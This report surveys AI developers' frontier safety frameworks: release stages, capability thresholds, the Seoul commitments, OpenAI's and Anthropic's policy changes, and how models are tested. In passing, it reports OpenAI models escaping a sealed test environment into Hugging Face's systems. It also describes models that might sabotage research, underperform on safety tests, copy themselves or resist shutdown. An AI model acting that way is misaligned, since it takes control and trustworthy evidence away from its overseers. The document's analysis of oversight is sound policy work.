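# What AI developers have committed to before releasing more powerful models

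## What a release decision is and how the commitments began

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, a dozen developers have published policies called safety frameworks. These link dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, to the safeguards a model needs before the company develops it further or releases it. A safeguard is anything that lowers the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering what users send it, or guarding the computers that hold it. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework.

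The companies wrote these frameworks voluntarily and can rewrite them. They also compete, and the standing fear is that they will race, speeding up or cutting safeguards because they think a rival will otherwise get ahead. A framework is a company's attempt to decide, before it faces that pressure, what it will do. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that lawmakers now use the frameworks as a point of reference, so their wording matters beyond the companies that wrote them.

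### What a company can still take back

A company decides several times whether to let a model go further, and it can take back less each time.

The first stage is pre-training, in which thousands of chips adjust billions of internal numbers over weeks or months until the model predicts text well. These numbers are called the model weights, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. The company can still undo almost everything at this stage by stopping the run or deleting the weights, though it loses money and time. But nobody can recall a stolen copy, so OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires security controls on sufficiently dangerous models while the company is still developing them.

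The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts large numbers of tasks, such as fixing a faulty program, a grader scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Developers can halt this stage too. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed in August that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to deploy, and was holding back its largest planned run. But a model at this stage runs code and uses tools, and halting training does not undo what the model has already done with them. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI models got out of their sealed environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that the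 main model involved was a research model OpenAI had no plan to release. OpenAI now cuts frontier training off from the internet and can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

The company then deploys the model internally, meaning its own staff start using it for real work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats this as a separate stage between research and external release, and requires a model to pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next. The review matters because a model in internal use can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure, according to 日本時事新聞's summary of the document. Management can withdraw the model from staff at short notice, but anything it has written into the code stays there until somebody finds it. In the worst case, which Anthropic describes in its *Responsible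 Scaling Policy* (2026), a model that an AI company relies on heavily could interfere with the training of its successors and with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe.

Under limited access, a developer gives the model to chosen outsiders, such as safety testers, government bodies and vetted professionals. OpenAI runs one such programme for cyber defenders and another for life scientists. The weights stay on servers the developer controls, so it can close an account, tighten a filter or switch the model off, but it cannot take back an answer that somebody has already used. In a staged release, the developer opens the model to a few vetted users first, then to wider groups as evidence and safeguards improve.

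General release makes the model available to the public or to any paying customer. A developer that hosts the model can still withdraw it, though this would anger customers whose products depend on it. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can no longer withdraw them or control what happens to that copy of the model, so every safeguard becomes optional for the user. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) points out that anyone who has the weights, including someone who stole them, may be able to undo the refusal training.

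So a promise that takes effect only at general release comes late. OpenAI's framework partly addresses this. A model at the level it calls High needs safeguards against severe harm before deployment, while a model at the higher level, Critical, needs them during development, even if the company never intends to release it.

### Promising in advance

An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model reaches a stated capability, the developer will take a stated action. The Carnegie Endowment primer gives the example of a company that worries a model could act as an expert adviser and coach a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The company names that ability as a tripwire. If a model has it, the company promises to offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice, and to store the weights only where terrorists would be very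 unlikely to obtain them. If the company cannot do both, it should not deploy the model or even keep it. In practice that probably means pausing further development once warning signs appear, because by the time a model has clearly crossed the line, the company already has a model it promised not to keep. The primer therefore suggests acting earlier, when tests indicate that the tripwire is near.

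The primer was written by someone who had helped develop the idea in 2023 and was privately encouraging companies to adopt it, so it is an advocate's case, though fairly candid about the difficulties. Its best political argument is that people who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive can still agree on what to do if they arrive. People who expect them soon get safeguards soon, while those who expect them never to arrive commit to little more than the cost of testing. The commitments also help companies plan, because safeguards take a long time to build and a written tripwire gives the security team a target for hiring and budgeting. Anthropic reported that several of its teams had to expand sharply to have a reasonable chance of being ready for the next level in its policy.

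Rapid progress makes both arguments stronger. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, with no safeguards in place, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. Sixteen months later it had preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet its Critical level for cybersecurity. A company that waits for such a result before discussing how to respond will have to decide under pressure from a nearly finished model, a planned launch date and competitors about to release their own models.

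The faster capabilities change, the harder it is to write a useful promise about them. Anthropic, which published the first of these frameworks, now concedes that it cannot specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. It now recommends that developers give a "strong argument" that a model is safe. This standard reflects more honestly what anyone knows in advance, but it also makes a broken promise much harder to recognise, because people can keep disagreeing about whether an argument was strong.

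### History: GPT-2, GPT-4 and the first frameworks

GPT-2 was the first well-known language model that a developer held back, four years before any framework existed. OpenAI announced the text generator, which had 1.5 billion parameters, on 14 February 2019 but published only a version with 124 million. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate abuse or phishing. OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters in May and one with 774 million in August, leaving time between them for its own staff and outside researchers to study how people might misuse each size. It released the full model on 5 November.

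By then, a Cornell University survey had found that readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version, so the last increase in size added little credibility. OpenAI's own detector identified the full model's output about 95% of the time, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but nobody could tell from that whether the caution had worked or had been unnecessary.

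The episode also showed that a developer delaying release alone can't stop others from releasing a similar model. In August 2019, more than two months before OpenAI published the full model, two researchers from Brown University released a replication of it. OpenAI also could not have reversed any of the four steps if the findings had been worse, because it was publishing the weights.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but did not make it generally available until 14 March 2023, about seven months later. It used the time for testing and safety training, and brought in more than 50 outside experts to probe the model. That remains a long gap by industry standards. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes 2025 reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since then. Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's preparedness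 work, said automation had helped it strike "a good balance".

Long or short, the testing of GPT-2 and GPT-4 had no published stopping rule behind it. OpenAI looked at the model and then decided. The frameworks were an attempt to reverse that order. METR, a research nonprofit that tests frontier models, traces the concept to its own work in 2023 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and three companies took it up within nine months:

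- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. It set out numbered safety levels, loosely modelled on the US government's levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, with stricter measures at each level and a promise (since removed) to pause if they were not ready.
- OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December. OpenAI would deploy only models that scored "medium" or lower after safeguards, and continue developing only those that scored "high" or lower.
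- Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It listed capability levels and a range of possible safeguards but did not tie particular safeguards to particular levels.

Google DeepMind kept the most discretion. If a model's capabilities outpaced its safeguards, the company would pause deployment or development "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise early-warning tests. In 2024, an outsider could work out from Anthropic's or OpenAI's text roughly what was supposed to happen at each level, but could not tell from Google DeepMind's which option the company would choose.

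All of these texts have since changed. Anthropic has issued eight further versions of its policy, five of them in 2026. For example, in October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month interval its policy allowed. It then lengthened the interval to six months in an early revision, on the grounds that hurrying makes the tests worse. The reason is sensible and the breach was trivial, but Anthropic itself extended the deadline it had missed.

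### The Seoul commitments

Governments turned the companies' experiment into a common pledge at the AI Seoul Summit. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) with sixteen signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025).

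Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted that same February. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", explain how the company chose them and give examples of situations that would cross them. The company also had to assess risk before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. In the document's strongest sentence, signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep the risks below the thresholds.

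Taken literally, the pledge is a promise to stop, with no exception for a developer whose rivals continue. But each company sets its own threshold and judges whether its model has crossed it, so a company that set the threshold high enough could comply fully and still be bound to very little. A company may also change its approach later if it publicly explains the change, and it may withhold commercially sensitive details from the public. The pledge is voluntary and contains no penalty.

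Not all companies met even the easy commitment, which was to publish a framework. Ten months after the deadline, METR counted twelve published frameworks, compared with twenty signatories. The Seoul text covers halting both deployment and development, but only nine of the twelve frameworks contained conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. Only six companies' frameworks had both (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft), and Cohere's had neither.

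### Frameworks in force in December 2026

In November 2026, version 3.4 was still the newest Anthropic policy listed in METR's *Published company policies*. OpenAI's position is less settled. Its 2025 framework is formally in force, and OpenAI (2026) called it "the foundation" of its approach when it published a companion document on legal compliance in May 2026. In August, the company announced that it would revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment. At the end of September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

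None of the twelve companies that METR counted is Chinese. Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul commitments, but METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists them among the signatories that had not yet published a framework. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, whose open-weight models are used around the world, never signed. The gap matters more than the count suggests because a developer cannot reverse a decision to publish a model's weights. METR's entries for every company except Anthropic and OpenAI date from December 2025, and some of those companies may have published or revised a framework since.

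| Developer | Framework | Version and date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2, 15 April 2025; revision under way |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.0, current in December 2025 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | current in December 2025 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | current in December 2025 |
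| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | current in December 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | current in December 2025 |
| Nvidia | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | current in December 2025 |
| Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver | one each | current in December 2025 |
| Zhipu AI, MiniMax, 01.AI (China) | none, though signatories | December 2025 |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI (China) | none, and not signatories | December 2025 |
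| Mistral AI, Inflection AI, Technology Innovation Institute | none, though signatories | December 2025 |
| IBM, Samsung | IBM: summary of existing governance practices; Samsung: framework for on-device AI | December 2025 |

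## Setting the thresholds that trigger restrictions

Developers' frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer commits to adding safeguards or restrictions. Without a threshold, a promise to act once a model becomes dangerous means little, because it doesn't specify how dangerous the model must be. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* outlined the idea in 2023. Companies define their thresholds quite differently, and a few words can determine whether a model needs new safeguards.

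### From a feared harm to a threshold

OpenAI starts from the harm it wants to prevent, which is an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. It then writes a threat model, which describes how AI could cause that harm. In biology, the concern is that terrorists without expert knowledge could get it from a model and make a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI therefore watches for a model's ability to help such people, and sets the threshold at "meaningful" help to anyone with a basic relevant technical background, compared with the tools available in 2021. Before releasing a model that reaches this threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse, and it must also tighten security around the model's weights.

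Because OpenAI compares each new model with a fixed 2021 baseline, small advances add up from one model to the next. If it compared each model with whatever people already had, including last year's chatbots, every model would look like a small step and none might ever cross the threshold. Anthropic similarly measures its threshold for novel weapons against a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

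OpenAI sets thresholds only for dangers that meet five criteria. There must be a plausible route from the model to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to test for the ability involved. The harm must be severe, it must not have been possible in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. The three areas that met these criteria are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

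Under the testing criterion, a danger that nobody knows how to measure gets no threshold, however bad it might be. OpenAI put nuclear and radiological weapons on a separate list for further research, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. The same list includes models that deliberately underperform in safety tests, undermine their safeguards, or copy themselves and resist shutdown. Some of these abilities bring extra requirements once a model has crossed a threshold in one of the three main areas, but none has its own High or Critical level.

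### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI has two levels in each area. A model is High if it significantly increases a danger that already exists, and Critical if it creates a danger "with no ready precedent".

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Meaningfully helps novices create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process through connected equipment without a human |
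| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Meets either of two conditions on finding unknown flaws or planning new attacks |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or a fivefold speed-up on 2024 that lasts several months |

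OpenAI requires safeguards before deploying a model it rates High, but the safeguards differ by area. A model rated High in biology needs strong security and protection against misuse before outsiders get access. In cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions, before it uses the model internally on a large scale. For self-improvement, the only listed requirement is security, which seems inadequate because the model's main effect would be inside the company, where securing the weights does little to control it.

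In cybersecurity, a model is Critical, and so needs safeguards during development too, if it has either of two abilities. The first is finding and building "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. Nobody has said how many systems count as "many". The second is devising a new kind of attack on well-defended targets and carrying it out from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) restated both conditions in September, so they were still in use more than a year later.

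OpenAI's April 2025 framework largely left open how the company would respond to Critical models. In all three areas, OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It had not yet defined that standard, and said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. But the April 2025 version was still in force on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI designated its Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity. In the same announcement, the company set out the requirements for safeguards, which must robustly prevent attackers from using the model for such exploits and attacks, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own.

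The threshold worked as a warning, since OpenAI publicly applied its most serious label to its own model, but the plan for responding was less ready. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that models were already approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds when OpenAI announced its rewrite of the framework in August. An if-then commitment is most useful when the company has decided its response beforehand, but OpenAI published much of its response when it already had the model.

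### What OpenAI changed between 2023 and 2025

The first version, from December 2023, had a simpler rule. OpenAI scored each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, once without safeguards and once with them. It could deploy a model only if the scores with safeguards were medium or lower, and develop it further only if they were high or lower. The scores without safeguards determined how much security the model needed.

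Under its earlier framework, OpenAI could already release a model with high underlying ability if safeguards brought its score down to medium. The framework suggested that restricting access to trusted users might be enough. The 2025 version replaced this ceiling on the score after safeguards with a judgement that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

The 2023 method largely meant running the same tests again on the protected model, an approach OpenAI now calls "flawed". A model trained to refuse questions about weapons will do badly on a weapons test, but anyone who gets past the refusals can still use its knowledge. A low second score could make the model seem safer than it was. Under the newer rules, OpenAI lists the ways the harm could happen, matches safeguards to each one and tests how well those safeguards work.

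The change permits a release without any fixed maximum on the remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership can approve a model that its own staff rate High if it accepts the argument for the safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised "stronger requirements" for minimising risk, but the framework sets no maximum failure rate for safeguards and no probability of severe harm that the company would find unacceptable. The AI safety blog ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the new structure more sensible and approved of the attention to misaligned models used inside the company, but concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI does not say how sure it must be that the safeguards work. That criticism seems right, because the 2025 version describes a better way to assess the safeguards but does not say what result would be good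 enough.

Under its 2023 rule, OpenAI could keep developing a model with Critical abilities if safeguards lowered its score to High, and it could continue work that made the model safer in any case. In 2025 it promised to halt further development until it had specified a suitable standard. The newer rule appears stricter, but OpenAI writes the standard itself, so the length of the halt depends partly on how quickly the company agrees on one.

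OpenAI also changed which abilities count as Critical, and this got less attention than it deserved.

| Ability | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting unknown software flaws without help | Critical if it works "across all software projects" | Critical if it works in many well-defended critical systems |
| Helping anyone at all create a known biological or chemical threat | Critical | High |
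| Finding and validating a twofold gain in computing efficiency with no human help | Critical, as an example of autonomous AI research | Not enough by itself |
| Surviving and copying itself in the outside world | Critical, if it can pay its way with little instruction | On the research list, with no level |
| Persuading almost anyone to act against their own interest | Critical | Outside the framework |

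OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold became easier to cross, since a model can do enormous damage without being able to break all software. The other thresholds became harder to cross. In 2023, a model that could coach a complete beginner through making a known biological weapon would have triggered the restrictions on further development. Since 2025, OpenAI has been able to continue training such a model, but it must tighten security during development and add safeguards before release. A company that wants to keep training benefits more from this reclassification than from the new rule on deployment.

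Persuasion was the most conspicuous risk that OpenAI removed from its framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported for *Fortune* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It would still ban political manipulation under its ordinary usage rules and investigate influence campaigns. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this "entirely unpersuasive", arguing that OpenAI must still do its part even if society also has to respond.

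OpenAI's case for dropping its persuasion levels is stronger for everyday disinformation than for the ability it described in 2023. Propaganda usually does damage gradually, so people have time to respond. But the old Critical level covered a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest, which OpenAI called "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". Such a model, if it ever existed, would seem capable of severe harm. OpenAI could have raised the threshold for persuasion and kept the Critical level.

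### Anthropic's two columns

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, has a table of four thresholds. For each one, the table lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
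|---|---|---|
| **Known chemical or biological weapons:** the model significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds | Keep or improve current misuse filters, access controls, testing and security | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| **Novel chemical or biological weapons:** the model can replace scarce, world-leading specialists | Extend current protections to more uses and share the most worrying threats with policymakers | Make the same argument for well-funded teams, probably with much stronger security |
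| **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings:** people rely heavily on a model that could plausibly sabotage their work | Report on its abilities, behaviour, monitoring and risk | Make a strong argument that it will not carry out sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later catastrophe |
| **Automated research:** the model replaces top research teams or dramatically speeds them up | Run ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development, assess alignment and get outside review | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, malicious insiders and the model's own goals |

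The recommendations in the right-hand column are much more demanding in places. For novel weapons and automated research, Anthropic thinks a developer would probably need security at roughly SL4, the fourth of five levels on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Its own plan for automated research includes "moonshot R&D for security", which commits it to doing research but not to reaching that level. The recommendation also calls for controls on insiders up to and including the chief executive.

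Anthropic is fairly open about where it expects to fall short. It expects to meet the industry standard continuously for known weapons and misaligned models, though it doesn't guarantee this. It makes no such prediction for novel weapons. For automated research, it expects only to lead the industry in reducing risk, and it declines to guarantee how safe AI that advanced will be. It is therefore less confident about the two categories that call for the heaviest security, one of which concerns AI that could make all the other dangers arrive faster.

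Anthropic lists what it will promise and what it believes is necessary in separate columns because a developer that stops alone may let less careful rivals take the lead. Readers can therefore see the gap between the two, which few companies volunteer. But crossing a threshold no longer automatically triggers the measures Anthropic thinks are needed at that point. Under its earlier policy, the company had committed not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards.

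Anthropic's table also has no separate row for cyberattacks, the area where OpenAI made its first Critical designation. A model with Astra's abilities could reach one of Anthropic's other thresholds, for instance if it could sabotage an AI company, but attacks by ordinary criminals on hospitals or power stations fit none of the four rows well. OpenAI could therefore have to halt development of a model for which Anthropic has no dedicated threshold.

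### When progress doubles: from 9 to 81

Anthropic has tried harder to define its automated-research threshold in numbers than any of its others. The threshold is met if models could do the work of all Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also met if there is "dramatic acceleration", which roughly means that AI progress has doubled in speed and that automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason.

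Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a year in which developers use 3 times as much computing power and their methods become 3 times as efficient. Together these give 3 × 3 = 9 times as much "effective" computing, equivalent to using the previous year's methods on 9 times the hardware. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, and because the second year's gain multiplies the first's, the total is 9 × 9 = 81 times as much.

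Effective computing that grows ninefold a year doubles about every 3.8 months, while at 81-fold it doubles about every 1.9 months. The 81-fold rate is a high bar, and researchers who are twice as productive will not necessarily reach it. If chip factories cannot keep up and computing power still grows only threefold in a year, efficiency would have to improve 27-fold (81 ÷ 3) in that year. At the ordinary rate of threefold a year, that improvement would take three years (3 × 3 × 3 = 27).

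OpenAI's equivalent threshold is higher still. One of its two Critical conditions for self-improvement is that a model produces a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. On Anthropic's example baseline of a ninefold increase per year, a full year at five times the normal speed would mean an increase of 9^5, or about 59,000 times. OpenAI's condition requires only several months at that speed, and a superhuman research agent could meet the other Critical condition earlier. But on speed alone, developers should reach Anthropic's threshold well before OpenAI's.

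Anthropic revised its definition twice within five months of publishing version 3.0. In April, after further internal discussion, it made "some substantive changes" to better match what it had meant. In July, it settled how the definition applies if AI dramatically speeds up research but overall progress stays level because everything else is slowing down.

Anthropic decided that AI would not cross the threshold if it only offset a slowdown in progress. Suppose progress without AI tools fell from ninefold a year to threefold, and the tools brought it back to ninefold. Ninefold progress equals two successive threefold gains, so AI would have doubled the rate expected without it, but overall progress would be no faster than before. Under the July wording, progress must be double both the expected rate without AI and the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much. This example meets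 only the first condition.

The reasoning is sound if the aim is to detect a runaway process, in which AI builds better AI ever faster. Anthropic says this is the threshold's purpose, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". But several of the measures attached to the threshold, such as checking that models have not acquired dangerous goals, matter whenever AI does most of the research, even if progress is steady. The replacement condition would be met if models could take over from the entire research staff, but a company where AI did 80% of the work and progress held steady could stay below the threshold for years.

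In March 2025 Anthropic split its research threshold in two. The lower part gave an earlier warning, covering models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. The 2026 table has only the high threshold, although Anthropic notes that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements, which would be worth doing. The existing threshold's definition also determines which models Anthropic calls "highly capable", and so when it must get an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report (its regular assessment of the risks from its models). Narrowing the definition can therefore postpone outside scrutiny too.

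### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

The other large American developers worry about much the same dangers, but their 2025 frameworks set different thresholds. Some of those frameworks may have changed since.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, covers weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation, along with early work on models that might undermine human control. The manipulation level concerns models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Google DeepMind added it five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion, a similar danger, from its own framework. For automated research, a model reaches Google DeepMind's upper threshold if it can fully do the work of any Google team improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

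Meta begins with catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons, then assesses how much its model would contribute to them. If the model would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of Meta's threat scenarios, the risk is critical and Meta promises to stop development. If the model would help significantly but not enable the whole scenario, the risk is high and Meta promises not to release it. Because of the word "uniquely", the critical rating depends partly on what else is available, so Meta's model may no longer count as critical once a rival has released an equally dangerous one.

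xAI gives the plainest numbers. In its August 2025 framework, a model may answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons, and must lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict what they appear to believe. Anybody who can run the tests can check the results. But the first number measures how often the finished model refuses, not what it knows, so a model with expert knowledge of weapons could pass. That is close to the weakness for which OpenAI abandoned its 2023 scoring. And a pass mark that tolerates lying in nearly half of the cases is hardly strict.

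Microsoft rates models as low, medium, high or critical for weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy, and requires further review and safeguards before it deploys a model rated high or critical. Amazon sets one threshold each for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and promises not to deploy a model that crosses one until suitable safeguards are in place. Only AI that can replace human researchers altogether would cross Amazon's research threshold, so, like Anthropic's, it gives little warning of earlier stages.

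### What each kind of wording is good for

The case for flexible wording rests largely on early guesses that later looked wrong. In 2023 Anthropic set a threshold for models that could copy themselves and adapt to new environments without human help. A year later it concluded that those abilities, at the levels it had first considered, did not justify stricter safeguards, and it decided that reaching the threshold should lead to more testing instead. It also dropped a rule that tests should leave a sixfold safety margin, because the science could not yet support an exact number. OpenAI had likewise described its first thresholds as "speculative". A company that followed such thresholds rigidly would sometimes spend its safety staff's time on the wrong danger.

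Still, a precise threshold is useful even when it is wrong, because the company has to change it publicly. Anthropic's two revisions this year left dated entries and, for the July change, a reason that outsiders can dispute. A company can apply a standard such as "sufficiently minimize" or "strong argument" more loosely without changing the wording. Anthropic would like independent bodies, and eventually governments, to decide which arguments are good enough. Until they do, flexible wording mostly leaves that decision to the company that wants to release the model.

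Developers also have to choose whether a model's ability or its overall risk triggers restrictions. Ability is easier to test, and the result doesn't depend on how well a company believes its filters work. But the same ability is far less dangerous when only a few vetted laboratories can use it than when anyone can download the model's weights, so a rule based on ability alone would restrict some uses for little benefit. The OpenAI framework uses ability to trigger the review and the risk left after safeguards to decide whether the model can be released. That seems the best arrangement available, provided that someone defines an acceptable level of risk. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives a probability. OpenAI's separate legal compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, may also use a different definition of catastrophic risk.

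OpenAI may be moving towards triggers that do not depend on a finding about one particular ability. In September 2026 it argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If OpenAI makes this a rule, a team that is unsure whether its model is High or Critical would have to make a safety argument either way, so it would be less tempted to find that the model falls just short.

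Developers can set thresholds by how dangerous a model is (an absolute standard) or by how much danger it adds to what other developers' models already pose (a marginal standard). A reasonable argument for the marginal standard is that withholding a well-protected model may prevent very little harm if an equally capable and badly protected one is already free to download. OpenAI allows itself to lower its requirements in some such cases. Anthropic gave up its purely absolute standard in 2026 because it feared that careful developers would fall behind while the least careful set the pace of development.

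But every developer can make this argument about marginal risk at once. If five companies release equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that stopping alone would leave most of the danger in place, and all five continue. Developers therefore need to disclose the absolute risk even when they base the decision on marginal risk. Anthropic has promised to say when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the total. If a marginal argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's chief executive needs the explicit agreement of both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve the Risk Report.

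## Testing whether a model has reached a threshold

A threshold restricts a company only after someone decides that a model has reached it, and the company that built the model runs most of the tests used to decide. Developers report these tests in a system card, which they publish with a model to describe its risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes this process in unusual detail. Fable and Mythos have the same weights, but anyone can use Fable, while Mythos has looser restrictions in biology and cybersecurity and is open only to vetted users.

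### From the first snapshot to a verdict

Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model saved during training. It then bases its decision on the version it plans to release, taking into account how quickly the model's abilities improved during training. If the company doesn't expect a model to advance the frontier, it may skip the most laborious tests, such as uplift trials, which measure how much better people do a task with the model's help. It would then be relying on that expectation without running the tests most likely to show it was wrong.

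Testers then try to draw out everything the model can do, a step known as elicitation. Because refusals would hide what a finished model can do, Anthropic also tests a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Even that version of Mythos 5.1 occasionally refused or underperformed on dangerous biology tasks, though Anthropic doesn't think this affected its conclusions. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some earlier tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. Still, mistakes in elicitation can only make a model seem less capable than it is.

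Automated benchmarks are the easiest evidence to gather. On two long virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. On a virology test that includes images, it scored 0.58, while human experts had averaged 0.221. Anthropic concluded from these results only that the model "may cross" its threshold for known biological and chemical weapons. The threshold is about whether a novice with the model could carry out a long laboratory project, and beating experts on a test doesn't establish that.

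Human trials address that question more directly, but they are slow and their results are noisy. Anthropic asked specialists to rate the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond a simple web search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. No specialist has yet given any Anthropic model a 4.

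In another exercise, five biologists, each working with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The two teams with plant specialists did slightly better than the three without. But the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This is some evidence that the model could replace scarce experts, which is the ability that the threshold concerns. Anthropic nevertheless decided that Mythos 5.1 fell short of its novel-weapons threshold, though it still applied extra biology safeguards. It cited the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and errors that only an expert would catch.

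The last step is to weigh the evidence and decide whether the model has reached the threshold. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, has a good complaint about this step. When Anthropic tested the next model, Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that people without it would have needed 15 working days to match the teams' work, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the novel-weapons threshold, but asked what number would have crossed it. He calls these borderline assessments "a function of vibes", though he adds that most of the resulting decisions are good.

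### Why developers increasingly say they cannot rule it out

A developer can conclude that a model has reached a threshold, that it has not, or that the evidence cannot rule out that it has. The third conclusion has become common because developers can rule out a capability only with a test that the model fails. If a model passes every test, the results show a minimum level of capability but no upper limit.

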